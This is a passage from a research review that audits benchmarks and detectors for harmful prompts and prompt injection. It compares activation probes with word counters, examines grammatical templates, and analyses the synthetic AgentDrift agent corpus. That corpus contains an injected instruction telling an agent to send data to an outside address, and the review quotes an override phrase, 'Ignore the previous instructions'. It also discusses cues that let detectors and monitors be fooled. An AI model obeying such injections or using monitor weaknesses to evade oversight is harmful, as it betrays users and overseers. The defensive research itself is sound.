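Deleting words can also make an attack harmless, so even a perfect judge of intent would score it lower. Two controls would help separate these explanations. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen words shows how much broken text alone lowers the score. And if a new probe trained on the altered prompts does well, the activations still contain a usable signal that the old probe did not use correctly.

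### Pairs that share a vocabulary

A fairer test leaves the text intact and pairs each malicious prompt with a harmless one on the same subject in similar words. *The Illusion of Intent* uses such pairs and reports that they expose further weaknesses in standard probes, but its abstract gives no figures. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) gives detailed results for such a test.

Schwarz had language models write pairs of requests with the same topic and a similar form, one asking for a harmful action and the other for legitimate work. After a manual review, 450 pairs remained, including a main set of 70. Schwarz trained probes for five language models and two TF-IDF classifiers on the same prompts from AdvBench and Alpaca. The broad test in the table compares new AdvBench requests with XSTest's safe prompts.

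| Classifier | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, 70 pairs | AUROC, 70 pairs, after training on other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and word pairs | 0.976 | 0.535 | 0.955 |
| Character sequences | 0.987 | 0.567 | 0.954 |
| Activation probes | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 | 0.980–0.995 (three models) |

The word counter nearly matches the probes on the broad test but falls almost to chance on the pairs. The probes also do worse on the pairs but stay above chance, giving the harmful request the higher score within a pair 83% to 93% of the time. This difference suggests that the two kinds of classifier were not using exactly the same information, and it is the best evidence here against calling probes mere keyword counters.

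The probes still raised too many false alarms. When their thresholds were set to catch about 95% of harmful requests in the original data, they flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in the pairs, but also 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. Yet they flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with the 40% to 80% that Wang and colleagues found, so alarming words alone evidently did not trigger Schwarz's probes.

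Llorente-Saguer's results suggest that XSTest may be an easy test for probes trained on AdvBench. For all three sources of harmful prompts, the probes separated these prompts better from XSTest than from Alpaca, although XSTest is supposed to be the harder comparison. Most XSTest prompts are questions, so sentence form may again be helping the probes. A set of harmless prompts is hard for a probe only if it contains the cues the probe learned.

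In the last column of Schwarz's results, where the word counter could learn from other pairs, its AUROC rose to 0.955. The generator had evidently used different vocabulary for harmful and legitimate requests despite instructions to keep topic and form alike, and careful review had not removed the difference. An automated second check matched Schwarz's labels for 94.2% of the requests but found matching form in only 72% of the pairs.

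*The Illusion of Intent* proposes a remedy called *Contrastive Intent Probing*, which trains a probe on pairs, but the same problem could affect it. Contrastive training generally rewards a classifier for separating the two members of a pair. A linear word counter's scores for the two members differ by w · (x₁ − x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are their word counts, so every word that occurs equally often in both cancels out. Activations don't cancel exactly, because they also depend on context, but the training still discourages reliance on shared words.

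The abstract reports a substantial improvement on same-vocabulary pairs in a pilot but gives no numbers. A word counter trained on the same pairs would show how much of that improvement can be achieved using only the words that still differ.

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, change how a probe combines evidence. Their probes score a conversation token by token, and they found that a few high-scoring technical terms could trigger an alarm in harmless biology or chemistry text. Earlier training data already included plenty of harmless specialist text, so they blame the scoring rule as well as the data. Their version averages the eight most suspicious 16-token windows and, during training, penalises isolated spikes in harmless examples. It increased recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 35.55% over a strong baseline. A single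 word is less likely to cause an alarm under this rule, but a stock phrase repeated throughout every attack would still trigger one.

### Reading a word counter's weights

A word counter is easier to inspect than a probe because each of its weights belongs to a word or phrase. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* examined the weights of its TF-IDF detector of successful jailbreaks. The heavily weighted features included instruction phrases such as "here are" and "start by", as well as refusal language such as "unfortunately" and formal words such as "therefore", which counted against a jailbreak. Another was "url_0", which looks like a placeholder for a web address that preprocessing removed. The study treats it as an artifact of the dataset or its preparation.

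These weights explain some of the detector's errors, such as flagging a refusal that ended with "here are some resources". But a large weight affects only the texts that contain the term. For the weakest model in the study, only three of 16 successful jailbreaks contained any of four typical instruction phrases, so those phrases can't account for most of what the detector got right.

The study used automatic rules to decide which answers were jailbreaks, and one of them checked for harmful or instruction-like text. The detector gives weight to "start by", but it may only have learned part of that labelling rule.

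### Changing one thing at a time

A probe's weights apply to unnamed activations, so they don't show which words affect its score. To show that a probe relies on a cue, an experimenter has to change the cue, keep the intent the same and see whether the classification changes. The reverse test changes the intent and keeps the cue. An unrelated edit of similar size serves as a control, since almost any edit moves a probe's score a little.

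*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) gives a small example of the first test. It reworded a harmless request for synonyms of "happy" to ask for synonyms "that I can murder in my essay's opening paragraph". Llama 3 8B answered normally, but a monitor on its activations flagged the request.

In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) ran the second test on whether people who share something they made want praise or criticism, a kind of intent unrelated to safety. Both versions of a message end in the same words, and only an opening clause reveals which response the sender wants. Kwon wrote the clause in eight ways for each intent and always tested on a wording that was not used in training.

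A bag-of-words classifier scored 0.48, which is chance, while a probe on a small Qwen model scored 0.74 at an early layer and 1.00 at a middle-to-late layer. When Kwon deliberately let the vocabulary of the opening clauses give away the label, the probe scored 1.00 at every layer. A probe can therefore detect an intent that word counts miss, at least for this simple contrast, but a perfect score alone doesn't show whether the probe detected intent or vocabulary.

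Researchers can also change the activations without changing the text. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) measured the average difference in activations between mildly and bluntly worded versions of harmful requests. It then added this "explicitness" direction to the activations for other, mildly worded requests. The share that an activation-based guard flagged rose from 26% to 91%, while adding a random direction of the same size left it at 26% to 28%.

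A direction derived only from harmless prompts raised the share to 70% at the same strength and to 96% at double strength. So for this one guard, the bluntness of a request affected the verdict even when its content stayed the same. The guard may also use information about harm.

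## Sentence grammar as a signal: part-of-speech templates

Wang and colleagues' probes flagged most of the harmless prompts that kept the grammar of a harmful one. An audit that only counts suspicious words can miss this cue, because two texts can have identical grammar without sharing any words.

### Commands, questions and opening words

*Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) separates a sentence's *mood* (for example, command or question), *tense* and *voice* (active or passive). Software can detect mood with little compute. The paper's classifier, built on the language-processing library spaCy, distinguished commands from questions with an F1 of 0.999 on rewritten versions of 200 short prompts. Long or garbled jailbreaks would presumably cause more errors.

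Grammatical mood reveals the label only if it differs between the classes. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that resemble them, and all 200 are commands, so a classifier can't use mood to separate them. If someone replaced the harmless requests with 100 harmless questions, mood alone would separate the classes perfectly.

Ordinary instruction data mixes commands and questions. Klerings and colleagues found that 59% to 87% of the prompts in three open collections used to train chat models ended in a command, depending on the collection and the training stage. The rest ended in a question. If a benchmark took its harmless texts from such a collection and all its attacks were commands, a detector could correctly label every question harmless from its grammar alone.

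The opening word can be an even simpler cue. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) counted opening words in VLGuard, a dataset for training vision-language models to refuse unsafe requests. "What" opens more than 80% of the safe queries, while "share", which doesn't itself describe a harm, occurs only in unsafe ones.

Such differences can start with the instructions to a generator. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) uses a language model to write data for a simulated bank. The prompts require each injected text to be a "plain imperative instruction", but the sample request from a legitimate user is a polite question that begins "Can you please". The prompts alone don't show whether the finished texts kept this difference or whether a detector could exploit it.

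### Two sentences with one template

A *part-of-speech tag* labels a word's grammatical class. In a common English tag set, VB is a verb in its base form, DT a determiner such as "the", JJ an adjective, NN a singular noun and IN a preposition. These two invented sentences have no word in common but the same sequence of tags:

| Tag | VB | DT | JJ | NN | IN | DT | JJ | NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
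| First sentence | Write | a | short | poem | about | the | old | lighthouse |
| Second sentence | Bake | some | fresh | bread | for | this | hungry | child |

*Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) defines a *syntactic template* as a sequence of tags that recurs at least a chosen number of times in a collection. To find templates, the researchers tag every word, count all runs of four to eight tags, and keep the 100 most common. One of their examples is the last seven tags in the table, which match both "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class".

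They found that language models repeat templates more than people do. When models summarised film reviews, 95% of the summaries contained at least one six-tag template, compared with an average of 38% for human-written summaries and the reviews themselves. Making the models' word choice more random hardly reduced the repetition. With one model, OLMo-7B, the share stayed between 95.8% and 97.8% at every setting they tried.

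Length explains part of the gap, since a longer text has more chances to contain a template. Per word, OLMo-7B used templates about as often as the human summarisers (0.041 against 0.040), but Llama 3 70B used them almost four times as often. In medical reviews, a formulaic genre, the shares were much closer, at 88.3% for the models and 83.3% for people. So if a model writes a benchmark's attacks and people write its harmless texts, the two classes may unintentionally differ in grammar. The size of the difference will depend on the model and the genre.

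### Tying a template to a subject area

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested whether models learn to associate a template with a subject area, which they call a domain. A template is a potential shortcut when it is much more frequent in one domain than in the data as a whole, or

P(template | domain) ≫ P(template).

In a jailbreak benchmark, the attack class would take the place of the domain.

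They built their training set from Wikipedia facts, each linking a subject to an object, such as Paris to France. They sorted the facts by type, such as the country of a place or the genre of a work, and gave each type its own template. They wrote two sentences per template by hand, had a language model write the rest, and checked the results. They kept the wording neutral because a phrase such as "is located in" would itself have revealed that the answer was a place. The finished set had 21,606 examples covering 17 types of fact.

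They then fine-tuned six versions of OLMo 2, an open language model, on this set: base and instruction-tuned versions with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The model's task was to supply the object.

The test broke the link between template and fact type by putting a fact into a template that belonged to another type. For example, the model might have to complete a fact about a country in the sentence form reserved for genres. Shaib and colleagues also varied the wording in four ways. The table shows each wording for the country template and the range of accuracy across the six models.

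| Wording | Example, to be completed with "France" | Accuracy, own template | Accuracy, another type's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with | 0.91–0.94 | 0.35–0.51 |
| Synonyms | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to | 0.91–0.93 | 0.35–0.44 |
| Antonyms | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with | 0.90–0.93 | 0.38–0.56 |
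| Random words, same tags | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under | 0.07–0.28 | 0.09–0.28 |
| Paraphrase, different tags | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and | 0.47–0.84 | 0.42–0.63 |

With the training wording, switching to another type's template lowered the models' accuracy by between 0.41 and 0.57. The abstract gives a mean drop of 0.51 ± 0.06, which matches the average and standard deviation of these six drops. Larger models did no better, as accuracy fell by 0.54 and 0.57 for the two with 13 billion parameters.

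The drop shows that the models had learned to use the template, but it doesn't show that they ignored a better clue, since the neutral wording gave them hardly any. "Is associated with" fits many facts about the same subject, so only the subject and the template indicated which fact was wanted. In one cross-template test, a model completed a sentence about the United Kingdom with "England" instead of "London", which counted as an error although the United Kingdom is associated with both.

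Shaib and colleagues interpret the high accuracy with antonyms as a sign that grammar can override meaning. The country example is weak evidence, because its antonyms largely cancel each other out. To "lack a detachment" from France is roughly to be attached to it, so "France" remains a sensible answer.

Accuracy collapsed even in a fact's own template in the random-word test, which isolates the tags best. The synonym and antonym sentences kept more than the tags. In the country example, they stayed fluent and kept small words such as "is", "to" and "a" in place. The models therefore seem to have learned a whole sentence frame of tags, small words and normal phrasing. Shaib and colleagues similarly suggest that the models overfitted to well-formed sentences.

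Shaib and colleagues planted a perfect correlation, with one template for each type of fact. Their results show that models can learn such a cue when it is present. A more basic limit is that the results don't show how often real benchmarks contain one or how strong it is there. Only counts on real datasets, like the one for VLGuard, can show that.

### Models with unknown training data

For models that they had not trained themselves, Shaib and colleagues propose a procedure in three steps:

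1. Collect templates, either from the documentation of a dataset that the model probably saw in training or by extracting frequent tag sequences from its prompts.
2. Put every test item into every template, and write the synonym, antonym, random-word and paraphrase versions.
3. Count an item and template as "in-domain" if the model answers correctly with the original wording, and as "cross-domain" if it doesn't. Drop items that the model gets right in every template. Then compare accuracy on the other four wordings between the two groups.

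They interpret the resulting profile as follows. A model that relies on grammar should do well in-domain, even with antonyms and random words, but much worse cross-domain. A model that relies on particular words should do well in-domain only with the original wording and synonyms. Equally high accuracy in all conditions suggests that the model has memorised the answers.

One test by Shaib and colleagues used Sentiment140, a set of tweets that the model must label as positive, negative or neutral. With synonyms, accuracy fell from 0.85 in-domain to 0.48 cross-domain for OLMo 2 7B, from 0.69 to 0.36 for GPT-4o, and from 1.00 to 0.44 for GPT-4o mini. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 in both. They call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative, because they could confirm only for OLMo that the training data included these templates. They did not test reasoning models.

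The sorting rule in the third step makes these drops hard to interpret. It groups prompts by whether the model got them right, and the test then uses slightly altered versions of the same prompts. Any model that does worse on some phrasings than others would show a gap between the groups, even if it had never associated a template with a subject. Sorting the templates by the dataset they came from, where the documentation allows it, would avoid this problem.

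OLMo's own results are also ambiguous. Its in-domain accuracy fell from 0.85 with synonyms to 0.46 with antonyms and 0.15 with random words. According to the key, this looks at least as much like reliance on familiar words as reliance on grammar.

Grammatical form also affected whether models refused harmful requests, as both Shaib and colleagues and Klerings and colleagues found.

### What remains after the words change

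Suppose a benchmark's attacks come from a few templates, and its makers replace every suspicious word to avoid planting keywords. "Ignore the previous instructions and send the file" might become "Feed the hungry cats and lock the door". Both sentences still have the part-of-speech tags VB DT JJ NNS CC VB DT NN, where NNS is a plural noun and CC a conjunction. A detector that had learned this sequence would flag both sentences.

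In a hypothetical benchmark, every attack follows one of five tag sequences, and each sequence also occurs in 1% of the harmless texts. A rule that flags these sequences would flag every attack and at most 5% of the harmless texts, for an AUROC of at least 0.975. Replacing nouns with other nouns and verbs with other verbs would change neither rate. In records of AI agents, a generator can also put whole steps in a fixed order, which the next section examines.

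Answers have typical forms too, and a later section returns to the difference in form between a request and advice.

Grammar is sometimes a legitimate cue. A prompt injection has to make a model do something, so it often contains a command, which is some reason to check for one. This becomes a problem when commands appear only in the attack class. According to *AlignSentinel* (2026), a common approach to injection detection treats inputs with instructions as malicious and those without as benign. Detectors built this way often flag harmless instructions that agree with the user's task. An injection benchmark needs such instructions as hard negatives.

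### A proposed grammar-only baseline

One way to measure the cue is to train a classifier on grammar alone, using either part-of-speech tags or function words. No jailbreak study appears to have published such a baseline, so this test is a proposal.

The closest published method is a rule-based detector in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026). It analyses the grammatical relations in each sentence to find commands, and labels a text as a prompt injection if it finds more than one. The rules also use some specific words, such as "please", so the detector doesn't rely on grammar alone. One of the paper's own examples, "Stop illegal immigration and start protecting citizens", is a political opinion that appears to contain two commands, so this approach could mislabel it as an injection.

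*Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026) reports strong results from classifiers given only four linguistic features of a text. But a language model assigned those features based on the text, so its interpretation of the content could have influenced them.

The proposed test needs two simple classifiers. The first is trained on runs of one to eight part-of-speech tags, a range that includes the template lengths in Shaib and colleagues' 2024 work. The second uses only *function words*, which mainly serve a grammatical role. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) lists 116 English function words, all of them determiners, prepositions, conjunctions or auxiliary verbs. The list omits pronouns, but "you" is likely to be common in role-play templates, so an auditor should run the test both with and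 without pronouns.

Both classifiers should use the proportions of tags or words in a text, because raw counts would also reveal its length. Punctuation should be tested in a separate run. Taggers give punctuation marks their own tags, so a tag classifier would have picked up the final marks that distinguished AdvBench from Alpaca in Llorente-Saguer's study. Finding that difference is useful, but it is little evidence of a difference in sentence structure.

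The scores need two reference points, chance and a classifier that sees the full text. *Did I Say Something Wrong?* (2016), a thesis on disruptive messages in Wikipedia discussions, set out this comparison for function words. If the function-word classifier does clearly better than chance, function words carry information about the label, even if the full-text classifier does better. If the two classifiers score about the same, the result is informative only when the full-text classifier scores far above chance.

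The result also depends on how the auditor splits the data. On the benchmark's usual split, the test measures how much a detector could gain from grammar under the published conditions. A second split, which keeps all texts from the same template on one side, shows whether the cue extends beyond individual templates. If the score is high on the usual split but falls to chance on the second, the classifier has probably memorised a few sentence forms. A score that stays high suggests a broader difference between the classes, such as commands in one and questions in the other.

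Neither classifier measures grammar alone. The survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) notes that the frequencies of function words vary with topic as well as style. Part-of-speech tags can also reflect the topic, since news texts contain many proper nouns and financial texts many numbers. Shaib and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that taggers make mistakes, particularly on text in another language. Encoded or deliberately misspelled attacks would probably produce odd tags, which a classifier could learn to recognise.

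A high score would show that a detector could use grammar to do well on the benchmark, but not that any particular detector does. Testing that requires controlled edits, as with the probes. An auditor could rewrite harmless texts in the sentence forms of the attacks, and vice versa, and see whether the detector's classifications change.

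## Agent records generated to a fixed pattern: the AgentDrift corpus

A benchmark for AI agents can follow a template for the order of events as well as the order of words, because its makers decide when an attack arrives and what the agent does next. Pinjari and Saint-Germain built their September 2026 corpus, AgentDrift, this way. They also measured the resulting artifacts and traced most of them to particular decisions or accidents, which makes the corpus an unusually well-documented case.

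### What the corpus contains

An *agent* here is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a function that searches an inbox or transfers money. AgentDrift has 12,536 synthetic records of agents at work, with 71,024 steps in total. Each step contains the agent's stated reasoning (its "thought"), the tool it calls, the arguments it passes, and the text the tool returns (the "observation"). The tasks involve email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records. Each record has 5.67 steps on average and 11 at most.

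Llama 3.3 70B wrote every AgentDrift record, including the tools' replies and the labels, in a single call per record, so no agent actually ran. The prompt supplied a task, a list of permitted tools and a *world*, meaning an invented user with an employer and three or four contacts. The world determines whether an action is legitimate. For example, sending a report to a listed colleague is routine, but sending it to an unknown address may be theft.

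The records fall into four categories:

- 4,000 benign records show an agent completing an ordinary task.
- 5,536 attacked records contain a prompt injection in an observation, and the agent acts on it.
- 1,500 failed attacks contain an injection that the agent notices and refuses.
- 1,500 hard negatives contain legitimate requests that look suspicious, such as a colleague asking the user to forward a document to the company's own audit address.

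A detector should flag only the attacked records. The corpus includes failed attacks to catch detectors that flag any injected text, whether or not the agent obeyed it.

### The label grammar

Every step has one of four labels. B marks a benign step, and H marks a hijacked step, which serves the attacker. I marks the injection point, where the observation contains an instruction that the agent later follows. F marks a failed injection, where the agent refuses the instruction in the observation.

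A *label grammar* is the fixed pattern of step labels that a generator must follow. In the table, a plus sign means "one or more" and {1,2} means "one or two".

| Kind of record | Number | Order of steps | Grammar | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign or hard negative | 5,500 | Benign throughout | B⁺ | BBBB |
| Attacked, full hijack | 3,136 | Benign, injection, hijacked to the end | B⁺IH⁺ | BBIH |
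| Attacked, partial hijack | 1,500 | Benign, injection, one or two hijacked steps, recovery | B⁺IH{1,2}B⁺ | BIHBB |
| Attacked, delayed execution | 900 | Benign, injection, benign, one hijacked step, benign | B⁺IB⁺HB⁺ | BIBHB |
| Failed attack | 1,500 | Benign, refused injection, benign | B⁺FB⁺ | BFBB |

One of the banking records has the string BBIH. The user wants to apply for a $10,000 loan and check the fees. The agent looks up a credit score (B) and an account balance (B). It then looks up the fees, and the reply includes a supposed policy requiring applicants to send sensitive information to an outside address (I). The agent registers that address as a beneficiary (H). The two opening steps match B⁺ and the last step matches H⁺, so this is a valid full hijack. If the agent then recovered and took one more step on the loan, the string would be BBIHB, a partial hijack. The string IHH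 is not valid for any category, because every attack must begin with a benign step.

The prompts specified the required order, and a program checked the main points before accepting a record. It rejected 3,364 of 15,900 candidates, mostly for using unlisted tools, but none for the order of their labels. A later check found that every released record follows the full grammar.

This consistency makes the labels easy to verify, but real attacks don't have to follow the same rules. An attacker could plant an instruction in the first document an agent opens or in several documents at once, and AgentDrift has no records of either kind.

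### Repeated phrases

Each category's prompt contained one worked example and an instruction not to copy it. The model still reused a few motifs heavily. Of the 7,036 injected observations, 28.9% contain an address at one fictitious domain, ext-audit.com. No other domain accounts for as much as 2%. Among the hard negatives, 75.3% mention $5,000 and 75.9% mention an audit address at the user's own company.

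Pinjari and Saint-Germain attribute this to the worked examples and to the generator's tendency to reuse a pattern it has seen. According to *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), a model also has no memory of its earlier batches, so it keeps returning to its most probable outputs. AgentDrift's generator produced each record without access to the earlier ones.

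Almost all (99.7%) of the injected observations are unique as complete texts, so a search for exact duplicates would have missed the repetition in shorter phrases. The four-word sequence "compliance review ext audit", for example, occurs in a quarter of the injected observations.

The fictitious domain appears in 2,035 injected observations, but this published count combines attacked records with failed attacks, so it isn't clear how many attacks the domain gives away. If all 1,500 failed attacks contained the domain, it would appear in 10% of the attacked records, and if none did, in 37%. The domain's frequency could well differ between the two groups, because the injections for the failed attacks came from a separate prompt.

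The $5,000 amount has the opposite effect. A detector could learn it as a sign that a record is harmless, and would then pass the hard negatives without checking who receives the money.

### Early injections

The prompt for full hijacks called for one to three benign steps before the injection, which limited the injection to steps 2 to 4. It arrives at step 3 in 2,850 of the 3,136 records. In the partial hijacks, delayed executions and failed attacks, it arrives at step 2 in 3,890 of 3,900 records. The grammar allowed later positions in these records, so the narrow range probably comes from the worked examples or the model's tendencies.

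Based on these counts, guessing step 3 as the injection point for every attacked record, without reading any of them, is right 51% of the time. Guessing step 2 or step 3 according to which of the three attack patterns was used is right 95% of the time.

The injection's position also weakens the test that the failed attacks were meant to provide. The injection arrives at step 3 or 4 in 2,976 successful attacks but in only seven failed ones. A detector that recognises injected text and counts steps could therefore identify more than half of the successful attacks without checking what the agent did next. Step 2 is less informative, with 2,560 successful attacks and 1,493 failed ones.

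Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found a similar cue in records of agents that fail without any attacker. The task is to identify the decisive step, after which failure was unavoidable. On three sets of airline and retail tasks, always choosing the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time.

The cause was a labelling convention. When no single action had put the goal out of reach, the label marked the point where the agent gave up, usually the end of the run. On failures where replaying the run confirmed a decisive step, the rule's performance fell to near chance.

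Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting a method's *positional lift*,

L = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best position-only rule.

Their standard rules pick the first, middle or last step. In AgentDrift, the first and last are always wrong because the grammar requires at least one step on either side of the injection. A fair comparison would use step 3, the best fixed step. A method that located 90% of AgentDrift's injections would have a lift of about 39 percentage points over that baseline.

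### Names that identify the category

The most damaging artifact came from the timing of the computing jobs. Pinjari and Saint-Germain planned one pool of 50 worlds for each of the five subject areas, or domains. Six jobs then generated each domain's records, one for each of the three attack patterns and three other categories. The first job was supposed to create the pool and save it for the rest.

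But the jobs started at the same time, and in four domains some began before a saved pool existed and created their own. These domains ended up with 271 to 293 worlds each, close to the 300 that six separate pools would produce. Most of these worlds occur in only one kind of record, so the name of the user or the employer is usually enough to tell whether the record contains a successful attack. The email jobs started after the pool had been saved, so they share 47 worlds.

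Medical researchers call a similar problem *identity confounding*. If recordings of the same patient occur in both the training and the test data, a classifier can recognise the patient and reproduce the diagnosis from the training data. In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, classifiers trained on randomly split movement recordings could identify individual participants with perfect accuracy.

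The same study also tested for confounding by giving all of a participant's recordings the same randomly chosen diagnosis and retraining the classifier. The movements then had no real connection to the diagnosis, so average accuracy above chance had to come from recognising people. An auditor of AgentDrift could shuffle the labels of whole worlds in the same way. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* notes that the method isn't directly applicable when one subject can have several labels, so it would not suit the email records, where each world occurs in several categories.

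Pinjari and Saint-Germain used a simpler test, a lookup table that ignores everything the agent does. For each test record, the table predicts the most common category for that record's world in the training data. If the world does not appear there, it predicts "benign".

| Domain | Test records | Correct on attacked or not |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 390 | 47.7% |
| Banking | 321 | 96.9% |
| Web | 390 | 93.3% |
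| Coding | 390 | 96.2% |
| Medical | 390 | 98.2% |
| All | 1,881 | 86.1% |

Always predicting "not attacked" would be right for 55.8% of the test records. The email records serve as a control because the same model wrote them under the same instructions, but their categories shared the same worlds. The lookup was useless on these records, which strongly supports the explanation that separate pools caused the leak.

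### Keywords and a six-feature model

Pinjari and Saint-Germain also counted 26 suspicious terms, including "security notice", "per policy", "transfer" and "audit". Separately, they checked whether the agent sent anything to an address outside the user's world.

They then trained a logistic regression on six features of each record: the number of steps, the number of outside recipients, whether it had any outside recipients, whether it had any outside web addresses, the number of calls to tools that send or change something, and the number of different keywords. In the table below, the first two columns of figures cover the whole corpus and the last covers the test records.

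| Category | Contains a keyword | Has an outside recipient | Flagged by the six-feature model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 71.0% | 53.7% | 55.4% |
| Benign | 23.9% | 10.0% | 10.5% |
| Failed attack | 94.7% | 7.9% | 18.7% |
| Hard negative | 97.3% | 9.9% | 11.6% |

A detector that flagged any record with a keyword would flag nearly every hard negative, so these records defeat the simplest keyword filter. But the keywords are more common in hard negatives than in attacks, so their presence still carries information about the label, by suggesting that a record is benign. Combined with the $5,000 amount and the internal audit address, they could help a classifier recognise the hard negatives as a group.

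The six-feature model reached an AUROC of 0.734 and an F1 of 0.647. Its recall was 88.0% on full hijacks, but only 23.1% on delayed executions and 8.2% on partial hijacks.

Most of this performance seems to come from the two features that measure outside recipients, which have the largest weights in the model. Based on counts from the whole corpus, a rule that flags every record with an outside recipient would catch 53.7% of attacks and classify about 74% of all records correctly. The six-feature model does no better on the test records.

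### Does the benchmark require sequence modelling?

Pinjari and Saint-Germain conclude from the six-feature model that the benchmark "cannot be solved without sequence modeling", meaning that a detector must consider the steps in order. They argue that a partial hijack or delayed execution hides one or two bad steps among normal ones, so totals for the whole record obscure the evidence.

The lookup's result contradicts the broad form of this claim. According to the published counts, the six-feature model classified 1,379 of 1,881 records correctly (73.3%), made up of 460 attacked records and 919 others. The lookup classified 86.1% correctly without using any information about the sequence. It doesn't solve the benchmark either, but it shows that a stronger shortcut model was available than the one chosen to represent shortcuts.

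The six features leave out names, the raw text and the position of the injection, where the main artifacts lie. The model's low score shows that these features are not enough, but it is weak evidence about shortcuts the model had no way to use. The finding that 20.4% of attacks have "no surface tell" is limited in the same way. These attacks have no outside recipient, no outside web address and no term from the keyword list, but they may contain other telltale words.

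A bag-of-words model trained on the full text would be a much better test, but Pinjari and Saint-Germain do not report one, so AgentDrift's lexical floor is unknown. Such a model might do well on the patterns that the six-feature model missed. The prompt for partial hijacks required the agent to say what had gone wrong when it recovered, which probably produced recognisable phrases. The six features evidently did not capture this information, since the model flagged partial hijacks less often than benign records.

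Failed attacks may be just as recognisable. The prompt used to generate them required two or three sentences explaining the refusal, and these explanations average 54 words, while the average thought in the corpus is only 79 characters long. A real agent might ignore an injection and carry on without comment, so a detector trained to look for explanations could wrongly conclude that the agent had complied.

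Length is another cue that the six features miss. Injected observations average 189 characters, compared with 88 for all observations, because they contain both a normal reply and the planted instruction. A detector could use this difference to help find injections.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain also argue that the generator's style shouldn't work as a shortcut for separating the classes, because attacked and other records share the same generator, worlds and tools. But their own lookup shows that most worlds in four of the five domains were not shared. Each category also had its own instructions and worked example, so one generator could still write in different styles for different categories.

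### A detector that reads the sequence

In their follow-up, *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) test a detector that does process the steps in order. They use a fixed language model to turn the text of each step into an embedding and add four features about outside addresses. A small neural network then processes the whole record, predicts whether an attack succeeded and labels every step.

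They trained and tested DriftNet on a split with no tasks shared between the training and test sets. It reached an F1 of 0.983 and flagged none of the 218 failed attacks and 2.9% of the hard negatives. It found the exact injection point in 98.7% of the attacked records. The six-feature model, retrained on the same split, reached an F1 of 0.678.

Records on the two sides of the task split still shared worlds. On this split the lookup was right for 86.9% of the records, against 55.0% for always predicting the more common class. DriftNet's embeddings include names and companies, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain acknowledge that these could account for part of its success at classifying whole records. They argue that names can't explain the step labels, because a user's identity doesn't determine where in a record the injection occurs.

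The label grammar undermines this argument. Each job produced only one kind of record, so in four domains a name often identifies the attack pattern as well as the category. The pattern nearly fixes the position of the injection. For example, a six-step full hijack will usually have the labels BBIHHH. According to the published counts, the kind of record and its number of steps predict every label correctly in at least 88% of the corpus. A model that recognised the user could therefore get many step labels right without understanding the attack.

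There is no direct evidence that DriftNet does this, and the email results count against it. Names are a poor guide to the category in the email records, yet DriftNet's F1 there was 0.990, so something other than identity must account for that score. It could be the agent's behaviour, or it could be the repeated phrases and fixed positions, which the email records also contain. Tests with anonymised records or unseen worlds would help show which, but Pinjari and Saint-Germain leave both to future work.

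The researchers read all 12 attacks that DriftNet missed. In nine of them, the observation labelled as the injection contained no readable instruction, so the researchers attribute these errors at least partly to noise in the generated data. It would also be useful to check whether DriftNet flagged other attacks that lack a readable instruction. If it did, a researcher could examine whether it was responding to the agent's later actions or to an artifact.

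### The reviewer that rejected the hard negatives

After generation, Pinjari and Saint-Germain had the same Llama model rate every record "good" or "bad". The model approved 89.6% of the benign records but only 3.6% of full hijacks and 1.4% of delayed executions. It rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives.

Many of the reviewer's objections were plainly wrong. It often complained that the labels were in the wrong order, although the automatic check had found the order correct in every record. It also objected that the injection in attacked records was too obvious or not threatening enough. Those objections concern the quality of the attack, so a "bad" verdict did not always mean that the reviewer disputed the label.

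For the hard negatives, the reviewer disputed the label. It classified these records as malicious because they contained suspicious content, but they were designed to contain such surface cues without being malicious.

A manual audit confirmed that the reviewer was wrong. The auditors read 1,200 records, 200 of each of the six kinds, and found 99.6% correct, counting a record as correct only if every step label was right. Pinjari and Saint-Germain therefore kept the reviewer's verdicts as notes instead of using them to filter the corpus. Filtering would have reduced the hard negatives from 1,500 to six. This is an extreme form of the rejection of suspicious-looking harmless texts that Gardner and colleagues modelled.

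The reviewer may have lacked information it needed. Pinjari and Saint-Germain say its prompt contained the task, the domain, the attack family and pattern, a checklist, and the steps with shortened thoughts and observations. They don't list the user's contacts or company address, and without these a reviewer can't reliably tell an internal audit address from an attacker's. A stronger model with the complete record might have done better. The experiment shows only that this reviewer could not verify the labels, whereas the paper warns about language-model judges in general.

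Other studies give reasons to take the warning seriously, although they tested different tasks:

- Naagarajan and Streif asked a Mistral model whether agents had completed their tasks, and it called 99% of the runs failures. Ranking the runs by the probability it gave to that verdict produced an AUROC of 0.433. Success depended on the final state of a database, and a successful run could end with the same polite message as an abandoned one.
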